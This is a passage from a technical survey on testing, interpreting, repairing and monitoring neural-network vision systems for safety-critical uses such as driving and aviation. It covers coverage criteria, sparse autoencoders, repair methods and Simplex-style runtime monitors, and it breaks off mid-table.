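Without a warning, explanations lowered people's opinion of the affected network from 4 to 3, but only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected it. Concept scores also depended on knowing what to look for when researchers applied them to the X-rays. They revealed tags and stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but affected and sound networks looked alike when the tests covered only medical concepts.

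Examining the data may work better than examining the network for cues that people cannot see. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one irrelevant property, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the dataset contains a shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a widely available set of COVID-19 X-rays assembled by computer scientists, but none in three sets assembled by medical professionals. It still requires a list of properties to look for.

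### Extracting features with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders search for concepts that nobody has named in advance. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, possibly because the network spreads each feature over many units. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations x, converts them into a much longer list z, and reconstructs x from it:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vz + c.

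Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping the values in z small, so that only a few are active at once. Each position in z is a feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the image patches that activate it most.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92% accuracy. The autoencoder turned the 768 activations at each of 49 positions into 8,192 features. Some responded mainly to recognisable parts, such as the struts between a biplane's wings, but none was limited to one part. The 50 patches that most activated a landing-gear feature all came from Boeing 737s.

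Sharma then tested eight hand-picked features on 50 patches each. Blurring the area around the patch changed the network's answer in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random area of the same picture. But setting the feature to zero everywhere in the picture never changed the answer. The features showed where the evidence was, but no single feature determined the answer. The network may combine many features, so switching off a whole group might have had more effect.

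The place where a feature is active can also mislead about what caused the activity, because a transformer mixes information between patches. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) inserted patches into an image one after another and measured how far the feature's activity recovered. Patches chosen by tracing causes restored it much better than the patches where the feature was most active. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that changing features inside an image generator could reliably steer the pictures it produced, which is evidence that features have causal effects.

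Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, ran a more systematic test. They matched features to labelled attributes in bird photographs, then edited the photographs to change one attribute, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one. A feature that represents spots should switch on when spots are added. Features from trained autoencoders tended to respond correctly, while those from untrained ones scored near zero. For one common design, larger dictionaries of features matched the labels better but responded to the edits much less reliably, so a feature can predict an attribute without representing it.

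Three commonly used measures did poorly in the same comparison. One barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, another failed on the birds but worked on street and household scenes, and the third rated untrained autoencoders higher than trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reports a similar problem for language models. Autoencoders with partly random, frozen weights scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones.

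They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%, although all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where the dangerous cue may be rare. A network may use a hospital tag, for example, even if "hospital tag" is missing from the list of extracted features.

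### What aviation regulators ask for

Europe's aviation safety regulator, EASA, distinguishes two kinds of explainability in its concept paper on machine learning. Engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need to understand the network during development and after an incident. While using the system, pilots and controllers need understandable information about how it reached a result. For the first group, EASA sets at least three goals: a stronger link between input and output, detection of remaining bias, and the absence of unintended behaviours. It lists heat maps, local approximations and images that strongly activate a unit as illustrative examples of possible methods. EASA (2026) has since released a further version of the paper for comment.

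Inspection can serve the first two goals when an experiment follows it. If swapping a marker or pasting in a tag changes the network's answer, an engineer can say that the network uses that cue, and can then try to remove it. Inspection cannot show that a network has no unintended behaviours. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the padding even though they checked every class, and most people in the 2022 study did not reject a network with a planted fault. An inspection that finds no problems would be stronger evidence if the same team had first found most of the cues that a colleague had secretly planted in similar networks, but only evidence about the kinds of cue that were planted.

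EASA wants explanations for pilots to be understandable, relevant, timely, valid and suitably detailed. A heat map over a runway image meets few of these conditions, since the pilot would have to interpret it during the approach. EASA also asks for a stated level of confidence, a check that inputs lie within the operational design domain, and recordings from which investigators can reconstruct events. Engineers can provide all three with the confidence and detection methods described earlier and an ordinary data recorder, without explaining the network's internals.

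## Generating tests and deciding when there are enough

Swapping a marker on an X-ray or pasting a tag onto a picture tests a cue that somebody already suspects. To find unexpected failures, engineers need a way to produce many varied test images and to judge when they have enough. Since 2017, researchers have adapted methods from ordinary software testing for both purposes. These methods find failures easily, but coverage, the usual measure of progress, has turned out to be a poor guide to when testing can stop.

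### Neuron coverage and differential testing

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* to replace code coverage, which is useless for networks. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. In Pei and colleagues' example, a picture of a red car activates 5 of a toy network's 8 units, so coverage is 62.5%. If a second picture activated two of the other three, coverage would rise to 7 of 8, or 87.5%. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-unit example in which the same input covers 67% of the units at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

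Coverage does not reveal whether an answer is wrong. To avoid labelling images by hand, DeepXplore uses differential testing, which runs several networks trained for the same task and treats a disagreement as a sign that at least one is wrong. It starts with an image x that all the networks assign to the same class, picks one network j and one inactive unit n, and uses gradients to change x so that this sum increases:

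(sum of F_k(x) over all the other networks k) − λ₁ · F_j(x) + λ₂ · f_n(x).

F_k(x) is the probability that network k assigns to the original class, f_n(x) is the output of unit n, and λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. The first two terms push network j away from the original class while keeping the other networks on it, and the third raises coverage.

For camera images, DeepXplore could only brighten or darken the whole picture, cover one small rectangle, or add black specks like dirt on a lens. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks, on average one per second on a laptop. One steering network correctly turned left at a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker.

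Like the uncertainty methods that measure disagreement, differential testing cannot find an error that all the networks share.

### Fuzzing and concolic testing

Many later tools use fuzzing, which *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes in a survey of 89 papers. A fuzzer alters a starting image, runs the network on it, and usually keeps the altered image for further changes if it increases coverage. Many fuzzers detect errors without labels by assuming that a small rotation or a little fog should not change the network's answer. Some first alter images that recently increased coverage, while others start with images for which the network's output is uncertain.

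Concolic testing calculates new test images instead of making random changes to existing ones. The program runs the network on an image and records which ReLU units are active. As long as this pattern holds in the earlier layers, the input to any later unit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A solver can therefore search for a nearby image that activates a unit no test has yet activated. The program adds that image to the test set and repeats until it reaches its coverage target or runs out of time. Each new test requires solving an optimisation problem, and the program may never reach the target.

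### Does higher coverage find more faults?

A coverage target is useful only if reaching it takes thorough testing. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100% neuron coverage, and reports that further testing still found failures. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier tools probably found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, not because their coverage was high.

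To test this, Harel-Canada and colleagues gave two standard attacks an extra term that spreads activity more evenly over each layer's units, which raises coverage. They generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, containing more than 200,000 images in total. They compared coverage with the attacks' success, the naturalness of the images, and how evenly the networks' predictions were spread over the classes.

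| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the attacks | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Some of the negative correlations may be due to the method, because the added term competes with the attack's objective. The near absence of strong positive correlations is harder to explain this way. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal when generating tests, though they do not call it useless.

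In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (2021), Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues used natural images instead of attacks. They grouped similar errors and counted each group as one fault, since a hundred missed pedestrians in dark coats may have a single cause. They found no correlation between coverage and the number of faults on four datasets and five networks.

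Geometric diversity, which measures how varied the images are, did much better. It describes each image by a list of features from a separate pretrained network and calculates the squared volume that these lists span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1, while two similar ones with (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) score only 0.01. The measure doesn't require running the network under test, but it misses any difference that the pretrained network's features don't capture. Engineers can use it to choose between two test sets of the same size, but it has no natural threshold for when to stop adding tests.

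### Surprise, layers and deliberate damage

Newer criteria use more information than which units are active. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) measures how much the units' outputs for a test image differ from those for the training images, much as the distance scores for unfamiliar inputs do. Surprise coverage divides the range of these differences into intervals and counts how many contain at least one test image.

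Guo and colleagues cite a comparison of equally sized test sets in which surprise coverage rose with the share of adversarial images, while neuron coverage did not. However, surprise coverage hardly reflected how many classes a set contained. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) found in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* that surprise scores can be highly sensitive to randomness in training, so a test set's score could change when the network is retrained in the same way.

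*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) argues against treating units as separate on/off switches. It proposes a criterion called NLC, which adds up how much the outputs in each layer vary, both individually and together. The paper reports that NLC reflects both the diversity of a test set and its ability to reveal faults.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, reply that NLC can fall when engineers add tests. If two tests give a unit the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's developers suggested ignoring tests that lower the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the result is 62.5 if the smaller outputs come first and 100 if they come last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score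 by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so engineers cannot use it to decide when to stop adding tests. Two of these critics had helped to invent surprise adequacy, a rival measure, but readers can easily check their arithmetic.

Kim and colleagues also argue that a test set can find more faults without having higher coverage. A set of only adversarial images may find many faults while leaving ordinary driving untested. This is a fair defence of coverage in general, but it means that engineers need a reason other than the number of faults found to believe that a particular measure covers what matters.

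Mutation testing evaluates a test set more directly, by counting how many damaged copies of the network it can distinguish from the original. Engineers make these copies by altering the network's weights or planting faults in its training. If the test set distinguishes 80 of 100 copies, the score is 80%. In an experiment in Guo and colleagues' survey, this score was more sensitive to errors than neuron coverage or surprise adequacy. However, the copies' faults may not resemble those of the real network, and planting faults in training requires training each copy from scratch.

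In *ADEPT*, Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) combined these measures in one tool, partly because practitioners had said in interviews that the existing ones were hard to use. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system tests with an industry partner, adds that researchers do not always evaluate their methods in industrial settings.

Engineers often have more images than they can label. Guo and colleagues cite two comparisons in which choosing images by the network's uncertainty worked better than choosing them by coverage, and another in which a form of surprise coverage worked better than both. The error rate on images chosen to reveal errors will overstate the rate on the road, whichever method engineers use.

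### Covering the operational design domain

Full neuron coverage does not guarantee that any test shows a pedestrian at night. Engineers can check this directly by listing the factors that vary within the operational design domain (ODD), dividing each into a few values, and testing combinations of them. With two values each for lighting, clothing and distance, there are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of values:

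| Test | Lighting | Clothing | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Light | Near |
| 2 | Day | Dark | Far |
| 3 | Night | Light | Far |
| 4 | Night | Dark | Near |

Testing all pairs of values instead of all combinations saves many more tests as the number of factors grows. Ten factors with five values each have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations, which would take almost 19 years to run at one minute per simulated test. But there are only 45 pairs of factors, each with 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 pairs of values. Every test covers 45 of these, so at least 25 tests are needed. A standard construction covers them all with 50 tests, which take 50 minutes.

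Pairwise testing finds failures that depend on one or two factors, but the four tests above never show a distant pedestrian in dark clothing at night, which is probably the hardest case. Covering every combination of three factors would include this case, but would take at least 125 tests for ten factors with five values each. One test per combination is also weak evidence, because a detector that misses 10% of pedestrians in some combination has a 90% chance of passing its single test.

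Unlike most neuron-based measures, ODD coverage gives engineers a target they can explain, such as "every pair of listed conditions, with 100 images each", but it cannot cover a factor that nobody listed. Input distribution coverage addresses this by using an autoencoder to learn factors from training images, then counting combinations of them. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection, but a missing combination of learned factors may be hard to turn into instructions for a camera crew.

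Guo and colleagues describe a method that finds which features of driving scenarios most affect safety and uses them to place every scenario on a two-dimensional map. Engineers can then see which areas contain failures and which they have not tested.

### Searching for failures in simulation

When failures are rare, even a well-spread set of tests may not trigger one. In adaptive stress testing, a search program controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as sensor noise or the moment when a pedestrian steps out. It scores each run, with a bonus for a collision or a penalty that grows with the distance by which the car missed. It also penalizes improbable disturbances, because otherwise it might make the pedestrian sprint into the side of the car. Over many runs, it learns which disturbances lead to probable collisions. This shows engineers a likely failure they can fix, but it doesn't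 estimate the failure rate.

Importance sampling can estimate the rate. Engineers draw dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in reality and give each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If a scenario x has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the tests, the estimate from n runs is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the runs that failed.

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a pedestrian in dark clothing at dusk, and the car fails in 10% of these and in no others. The true rate is one failure in 100,000 encounters. If engineers draw half of 1,000 simulations from the dusk cases, they can expect about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is then 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000, with a typical error of about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need around five million simulations to be as precise.

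The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the engineers misjudge which scenarios are dangerous. Suppose the car also fails in one in 1,000 of the ordinary encounters. With 500 ordinary simulations, there is a 61% chance of seeing no such failure, in which case the estimate would be about 100 times too low. Engineers therefore need to keep sampling scenarios they believe are safe. The estimate also depends on the assumed frequencies. If dark clothing at dusk is ten times as common as the engineers assumed, the failures it causes will also be ten times as common.

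Reweighting corrects for how often a scene occurs, but it does not correct for differences in appearance between simulated and real scenes. A detector may miss a simulated pedestrian because the clothing has an artificial texture, or find one easily because the simulator leaves out glare. Engineers can measure the effect of these differences by recreating recorded scenes in the simulator and comparing the detector's outputs scene by scene. If the detector misses 10 of 100 real pedestrians and 10 of their simulated copies, the average miss rates match, but if it missed only two of the same pedestrians in both versions, the simulator is a poor guide to which scenes are dangerous.

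### Generated images and their labels

Generative models learn from real photographs, so their images may look more realistic than a simulator's. One tool in Guo and colleagues' survey uses a network to change the weather and lighting in road scenes, and searches for the conditions that most alter a steering network's output.

A simulator records where it places each pedestrian, but a generative model may alter or remove a pedestrian without updating the label. Guo and colleagues cite a study in which automatic checkers and people examined images from several test generators. Many of the images were valid, but their original labels were often no longer correct.

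Even a small percentage of wrong labels can outnumber the real errors. Suppose 5% of 1,000 generated images have wrong labels and the network is wrong on 1% of all the images. About 59 images will appear to show errors, but about 50 of these will be labelling mistakes.

Many fuzzers reduce this problem by discarding images that differ too much from the original, but this also rules out realistic changes such as nightfall. In the study, automatic checkers' results generally matched people's judgments, but were less reliable for complex images and for valid but unusual ones, which are often the most useful tests. People therefore have to review apparent failures before counting them. They should also check a random sample of the passes, because a network that fails to detect a pedestrian will pass the test if the pedestrian is also missing from the labels.

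## Before-and-after studies of repair

The weights that make a detector miss pedestrians in dark coats also contribute to its other answers, so repairing one mistake can cause new ones. Engineers therefore have to compare the repaired network with the old one to check whether the faults listed for repair are gone, whether similar unlisted faults are gone too, and what else has got worse.

### The repair loop

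Engineers usually group the failures, add similar images to the training set, then retrain and retest the network. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022) applies this procedure to six networks, four of them for in-car cameras that the supplier IEE Sensing was developing. A separate pretrained network extracts features from each failed test image, and a program groups images with similar features. An engineer looks at about five images from each group to find a likely cause, such as a head turned so far that one eye is hidden. The program then picks unlabelled images that resemble those in the groups, people label them, and the engineers retrain the network on the original and new training images.

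The table shows accuracy on the test images in per cent. The last column comes from retraining with randomly chosen images instead.

| Task | Before | After, images chosen by group | After, images chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of gaze | 96.0 | 96.7 | 95.8 |
| Eyes open or closed | 88.0 | 96.3 | 92.3 |
| Position of the head | 44.1 | 69.6 | 66.3 |
| Points on the face | 45.0 | 79.2 | 73.8 |
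| Traffic signs | 81.7 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| Glasses or no glasses | 84.1 | 97.1 | 96.7 |

Grouping the failures helped every time, but on the weak networks most of the gain came from having more images. For head position, adding random images accounted for 22 of the 25 points gained. The comparison also favours grouping, because the groups came from failures on the same test images used to measure the result. A fresh test set would better show whether similar unseen faults had been fixed.

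When suitable images are scarce, engineers can generate them. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) combines a driving simulator with a generative network that makes its pictures more realistic, and searches for scenes in which the network being tested outlines cars badly. The researchers added up to 900 of these pictures to 2,975 real ones, retrained the network and tested it on other real street photographs. The median overlap between predicted and true car outlines rose from 0.82 to 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. Using random realistic pictures instead gave 0.85, and training longer on the original photographs gave 0.84, so the search accounted for more than half of the gain here. Some simulators provide no labels, and *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) recommends labelling such pictures by hand before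 retraining.

### Choosing which images to label

Active learning is meant to reduce the amount of labelling, which is slow and expensive. Engineers train a network on a small labelled set, run it on a large unlabelled one, and have people label only the images for which the network's predictions are least certain. They then retrain the network and repeat.

Estimates of how much active learning reduces labelling vary widely. *ALBench* (2022) cites an image classification study that matched the accuracy of training on all the data while labelling 60% less of it. Comparisons under more realistic or more uniform conditions have been less favourable. *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues, 2019) found that the methods barely beat random selection. *An Empirical Study on the Efficacy of Deep Active Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested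 19 methods, and most of those that trained only on labelled images were no more accurate than random selection. Both studies found a larger benefit from semi-supervised training, which also learns from the unlabelled images.

The result also depends on how the random sample is drawn. Most of a three-dimensional body scan is background, so plain random selection wastes much of the labelling effort. *nnActive* (2025) tested eight selection methods on such scans. All beat plain random selection, but none reliably beat random selection that favoured regions containing organs or other structures of interest.

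Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2026), in *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline*, attribute this to choosing by uncertainty alone, which neglects small structures and picks many near-identical pieces of scan. Their method divides two-thirds of the labelling budget equally among the predicted classes and adds randomness to the early rounds. It generally beat the improved random selection across 24 settings.

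Counting images can exaggerate how much labelling work is saved, because the images a network is unsure about often contain more objects. At the chip company NVIDIA, Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020) trained six detectors on 100,000 driving images, then used them to choose 200,000 more (*Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*). Choosing images on which the detectors disagreed gave an accuracy score of 75.3, against 73.4 for random selection, but people had to draw 29% more boxes. The method with the best score, 75.7, required 92% more. A fairer comparison would have given random selection the same number of boxes.

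Lüth and colleagues point out that engineers cannot check how much active learning saves on their own project, because they would have to label a random sample as well, which would cost the money they hoped to save. Houben and colleagues thought there was too little evidence that active learning is useful for real data collection. Active learning also overlooks confident mistakes, such as scooter riders classed as pedestrians with 99% confidence, so engineers have to find those images through the network's failures.

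### Retraining only the last layer

When inspection has shown that a network relies on a shortcut, engineers may not need to retrain all of it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto photographs of water or land. In training, 95% of the birds had the matching background. The network's accuracy was only 73.8% on the worst group, meaning the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately, such as water birds on land. On plain grey backgrounds its lowest accuracy was 93.7%, so it had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

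Suppose one feature is +1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird, and another is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If the last layer adds the first feature to twice the second, a water bird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1 and is misclassified as a land bird. If the background feature's weight is reduced to 0, the score becomes +1 and the bird is classified correctly.

Engineers find such weights by freezing the earlier layers and training a new last layer on a small set of images in which each type of bird appears equally often on each background. This takes minutes on one graphics processor, even for large ImageNet networks. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes this method as the state of the art for this kind of fault.

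*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) confirmed the result on birds and then tested it on skin images. In the training set, nearly half of the harmless cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the cancers did. To balance the groups, the researchers pasted patches onto some pictures of cancers.

| Group | Correct before | Correct after |
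|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Cancer, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Harmless, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Harmless, patch | 100% | 95.8% |

Before the repair, the network missed about 35% of cancers, whether or not a patch was present. The repaired network found many more cancers, but false alarms for harmless cases without a patch rose from 6% to 22%. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from classifying more cases as cancer, not from ignoring the patch. The original training set had more than seven harmless cases for every cancer, while the retraining set had equal numbers of each.

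Heat maps suggested that the shortcut remained after retraining. Some units that the new last layer relied on responded to the patch when one was present and to the diseased skin otherwise. Retraining the last layer cannot separate the two responses, because that layer receives only one number from each unit.

### Provable repair

Retraining may leave even some of the listed faults unfixed. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) write each required answer as an inequality and use a solver to find the smallest change to one layer's weights that satisfies every inequality.

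A single weight w = 1 gives the output y = w·h, where h comes from the previous layer. Input A has h = 2 and gives y = 2, but its output must be at least 3. Input B has h = 4 and gives y = 4, which is within its limit of 5. Repairing A requires w ≥ 1.5, but keeping B correct requires w ≤ 1.25, so no value of w satisfies both. Raising w to 1.5 would repair A but increase B's output to 6.

More weights must change. Suppose the unit also adds a constant b, which starts at 0, so that y = w·h + b. Raising b to 1 and leaving w at 1 gives exactly 3 for A and 5 for B.

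A real layer has thousands of weights, but the problem has the same form, a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. This method works directly for the last layer. In earlier layers, changing a weight can switch later ReLU units on or off, so the output no longer changes in proportion to the weight. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by keeping two copies of the network. The original copy determines which units are active, and the repaired copy uses that pattern to calculate the output. Given enough time, the solver either finds the smallest repair for the chosen layer or proves that none exists.

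The method can also repair infinitely many inputs along a line or across a plane. The line or plane can be divided into a finite number of pieces on which a ReLU network is linear, so correcting the network's outputs at the corners of a piece corrects its outputs everywhere in that piece.

The researchers compared their method with fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the inputs to be repaired. They tested both methods on difficult photographs, foggy handwritten digits, and a rule that one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks broke. Before repair, the networks classified only 19% of the photographs and 20% of the digits correctly.

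| Fault | Method | Listed faults | Similar unseen faults | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult photographs | Provable repair | All 752 images correct | Not measured | Accuracy down 5.3 points |
| | Fine-tuning | All 752 images correct | Not measured | Accuracy down 13.4 points |
| Foggy digits | Provable repair | 100 digits correct at every level of fog | Accuracy up 42.9 points | Accuracy down 2.4 points |
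| | Fine-tuning | Correct at the sampled levels | Accuracy up 60.0 points | Accuracy down 3.2 points |
| Aircraft advice | Provable repair | None left on 10 planes | 5,176 of 5,466 fixed | 0 of 5,466 broken |
| | Fine-tuning | More than before | 5,250 of 5,466 fixed | 650 of 5,466 broken |

Provable repair did less damage elsewhere in all three tasks, but fine-tuning fixed more of the unseen foggy digits and did only slightly more damage. Fine-tuning's results depended heavily on the settings, and with another learning rate it lost 31.4 points on clear digits. The results of provable repair depended on which layer was repaired. For the photographs, the table gives the layer where repair did the least damage. In the aircraft network, only the last layer could be repaired.

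The guarantee covers only the listed inputs. The repaired aircraft network still broke the rule at 290 of the 5,466 unseen points, so a verifier checking the whole rule would still reject it. Later work tries to cover larger sets of inputs. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses interval bounds during repair to make a network give consistent answers for similar people, and reports that the repair carried over to as much as 93% of the input space.

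### Regressions between versions

A negative flip is an input that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test inputs that are negative flips. Accuracy can hide these flips because the change in accuracy depends only on the number of repaired answers minus the number of broken ones.

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 repair methods on five image datasets, using separate images for repair and testing. In just 11 of 63 cases, a method fixed more than 5% of the faults without lowering accuracy.

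| What the method changes | Average share of faults fixed | Average negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| The training data or the whole network | 14.8% | 1.94% |
| Particular layers | 6.0% | 0.94% |
| Particular units | 7.3% | 1.72% |

Methods that fixed more faults generally caused more negative flips. One of them, editable training, changes how a network is trained so that engineers can later correct individual answers more easily. On 10,000 images, it fixed about 1,260 of the original network's roughly 3,450 mistakes (36%), but it also made about 1,240 correct answers wrong (12% of all the images). Accuracy hardly changed, although a quarter of the answers switched between right and wrong.

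Repairs also worked less well on larger networks. One method fixed more than 70% of the faults in a small digit classifier but under 3% in a larger network, and it reduced accuracy on ImageNet by more than 10%.

Repair can also worsen other safety properties. A version of the repair loop from *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020), which groups failures by their heat maps, was among the best at raising accuracy but consistently made networks easier to attack. You et al. suggest that retraining on a few failures overfits the network to them. Averaging the confidence of the old and new networks reduced such side effects in their example, but a car would then have to run both networks.

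Some customers want no regressions at all. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) tried to achieve this at Fujitsu with a network that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes. Their program searched for new values for a few weights that affected the failures but had little influence on correct answers. They tried 66 settings, ten times each. They could correct some errors on pictures of the fronts and backs of cars without causing new ones on pictures of the same kind, but they could not do this for pictures of partly hidden cars, which vary more. When they ruled out every regression on both the training and test images, the program corrected at most one image. They add that engineers cannot easily guarantee that a repair will cause no regressions on images they have not yet collected.

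### Making a network smaller

Engineers also change a network's weights to fit it onto a car's small computer, while trying to keep its answers the same. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision. For example, 8 bits allow only 256 values, so if the weights run from −1 to 1, the values are about 0.008 apart and a weight of 0.003 rounds to 0.

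*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) reports that a compressed network can match the original's overall accuracy while doing much worse on a small part of the data, especially rare and unusual images. One plausible reason is that weights that matter only for rare images look unimportant on average.

Suppose 50 of 10,000 test images show wheelchair users, and the original network recognises 45 of them. If the compressed network recognises only 25, overall accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, and 20 extra correct answers about cars would bring it back to its original level. Engineers therefore need to test the compressed network separately on each class and condition that matters for safety, with enough images of the rare ones.

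### How much earlier evidence survives

Repairing or compressing a network can change its output on any input, so engineers cannot assume that results for the old weights still hold. The amount of work they must repeat depends on the kind of evidence and on which layers changed.

A proof applies to one set of weights, so engineers normally have to run the verifier again after a repair. This often takes seconds for an ACAS Xu network, but the verifier may run out of time on a larger one. If the repair makes only a small change to the last layer, the old result can still hold, provided it was proved with a margin. Suppose the proof showed that the score for "pedestrian" is at least 0.5 higher than any other class score for all allowed inputs, and the last layer receives 100 features between 0 and 1. If the repair changes only the weights in that layer, each by at most 0.002, then each class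 score moves by at most 0.2. The margin shrinks by at most 0.4, so "pedestrian" still has the highest score by at least 0.1.

Engineers can easily remeasure error rates after a repair because the labels on the test images remain valid, but they need fresh images if the old ones guided the repair. Unlabelled recordings can also help, by showing how often the old and new networks disagree. The new network can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the old rate plus the rate of disagreement. If both networks give the same answer on each of 30,000 independent images, engineers can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than one in 10,000 images from the same conditions.

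Retraining only the last layer leaves the features it receives unchanged, so detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs by measuring distances between those features, such as the Mahalanobis distance, give the same scores as before. Temperature scaling, conformal prediction and thresholds for abstaining all use the network's outputs, so engineers have to recalibrate them on images not used in the repair. If earlier layers change, engineers have to recalibrate the distance-based detectors too.

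Evidence about the data stays valid longest after a repair, because checked labels and the list of driving conditions that the tests cover do not depend on the network's weights. Engineers must still check any images they add for the repair. Evidence from driving on the road is harder to replace, because a software recall can give every car the new weights before any of them has driven far with them.

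## Experiments with monitors and backup systems

No repair removes every fault, so engineers also try to keep the system safe when its network is wrong. A runtime monitor checks the network during operation and can reject its output or hand control to a simpler backup. In experiments, this works well when the monitor can measure the danger directly, for example as a distance. Monitors that have to detect whether a network has interpreted an image correctly catch far fewer errors and reject many correct answers.

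### A doer and a checker

The Simplex architecture, also known as doer and checker, combines a complex controller that normally runs the system, a simple backup controller that can keep it safe, and a monitor that switches between them. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the complex controller is a neural network, and the monitor must switch to the backup before the network's next action could lead to a state in which the backup can no longer guarantee safety.

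Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its backup system brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the backup system must take over when a stationary obstacle is still 42 metres away.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a small rover that drives along a corridor. A network steers, while the monitor and backup run in an isolated part of the same computer. Their only sensor is a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. As an obstacle gets closer, the backup limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stops the rover. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within the lidar's 100-millisecond cycle.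 They also imitated a cyber-attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The backup slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover finished the course.

The backup normally must be proven safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this proof, so even the backup can be a neural network. In one case study, the checks prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

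The rover's monitor only needs to measure the distance to objects. SMIRK must brake only for pedestrians, so distance is not enough, and a monitor for its network has to detect indirect signs of an error.

### What a monitor can watch

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by the threat they address. The table follows this scheme but separates internal activity from output, which the paper treats together.

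| What the monitor watches | Typical check | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
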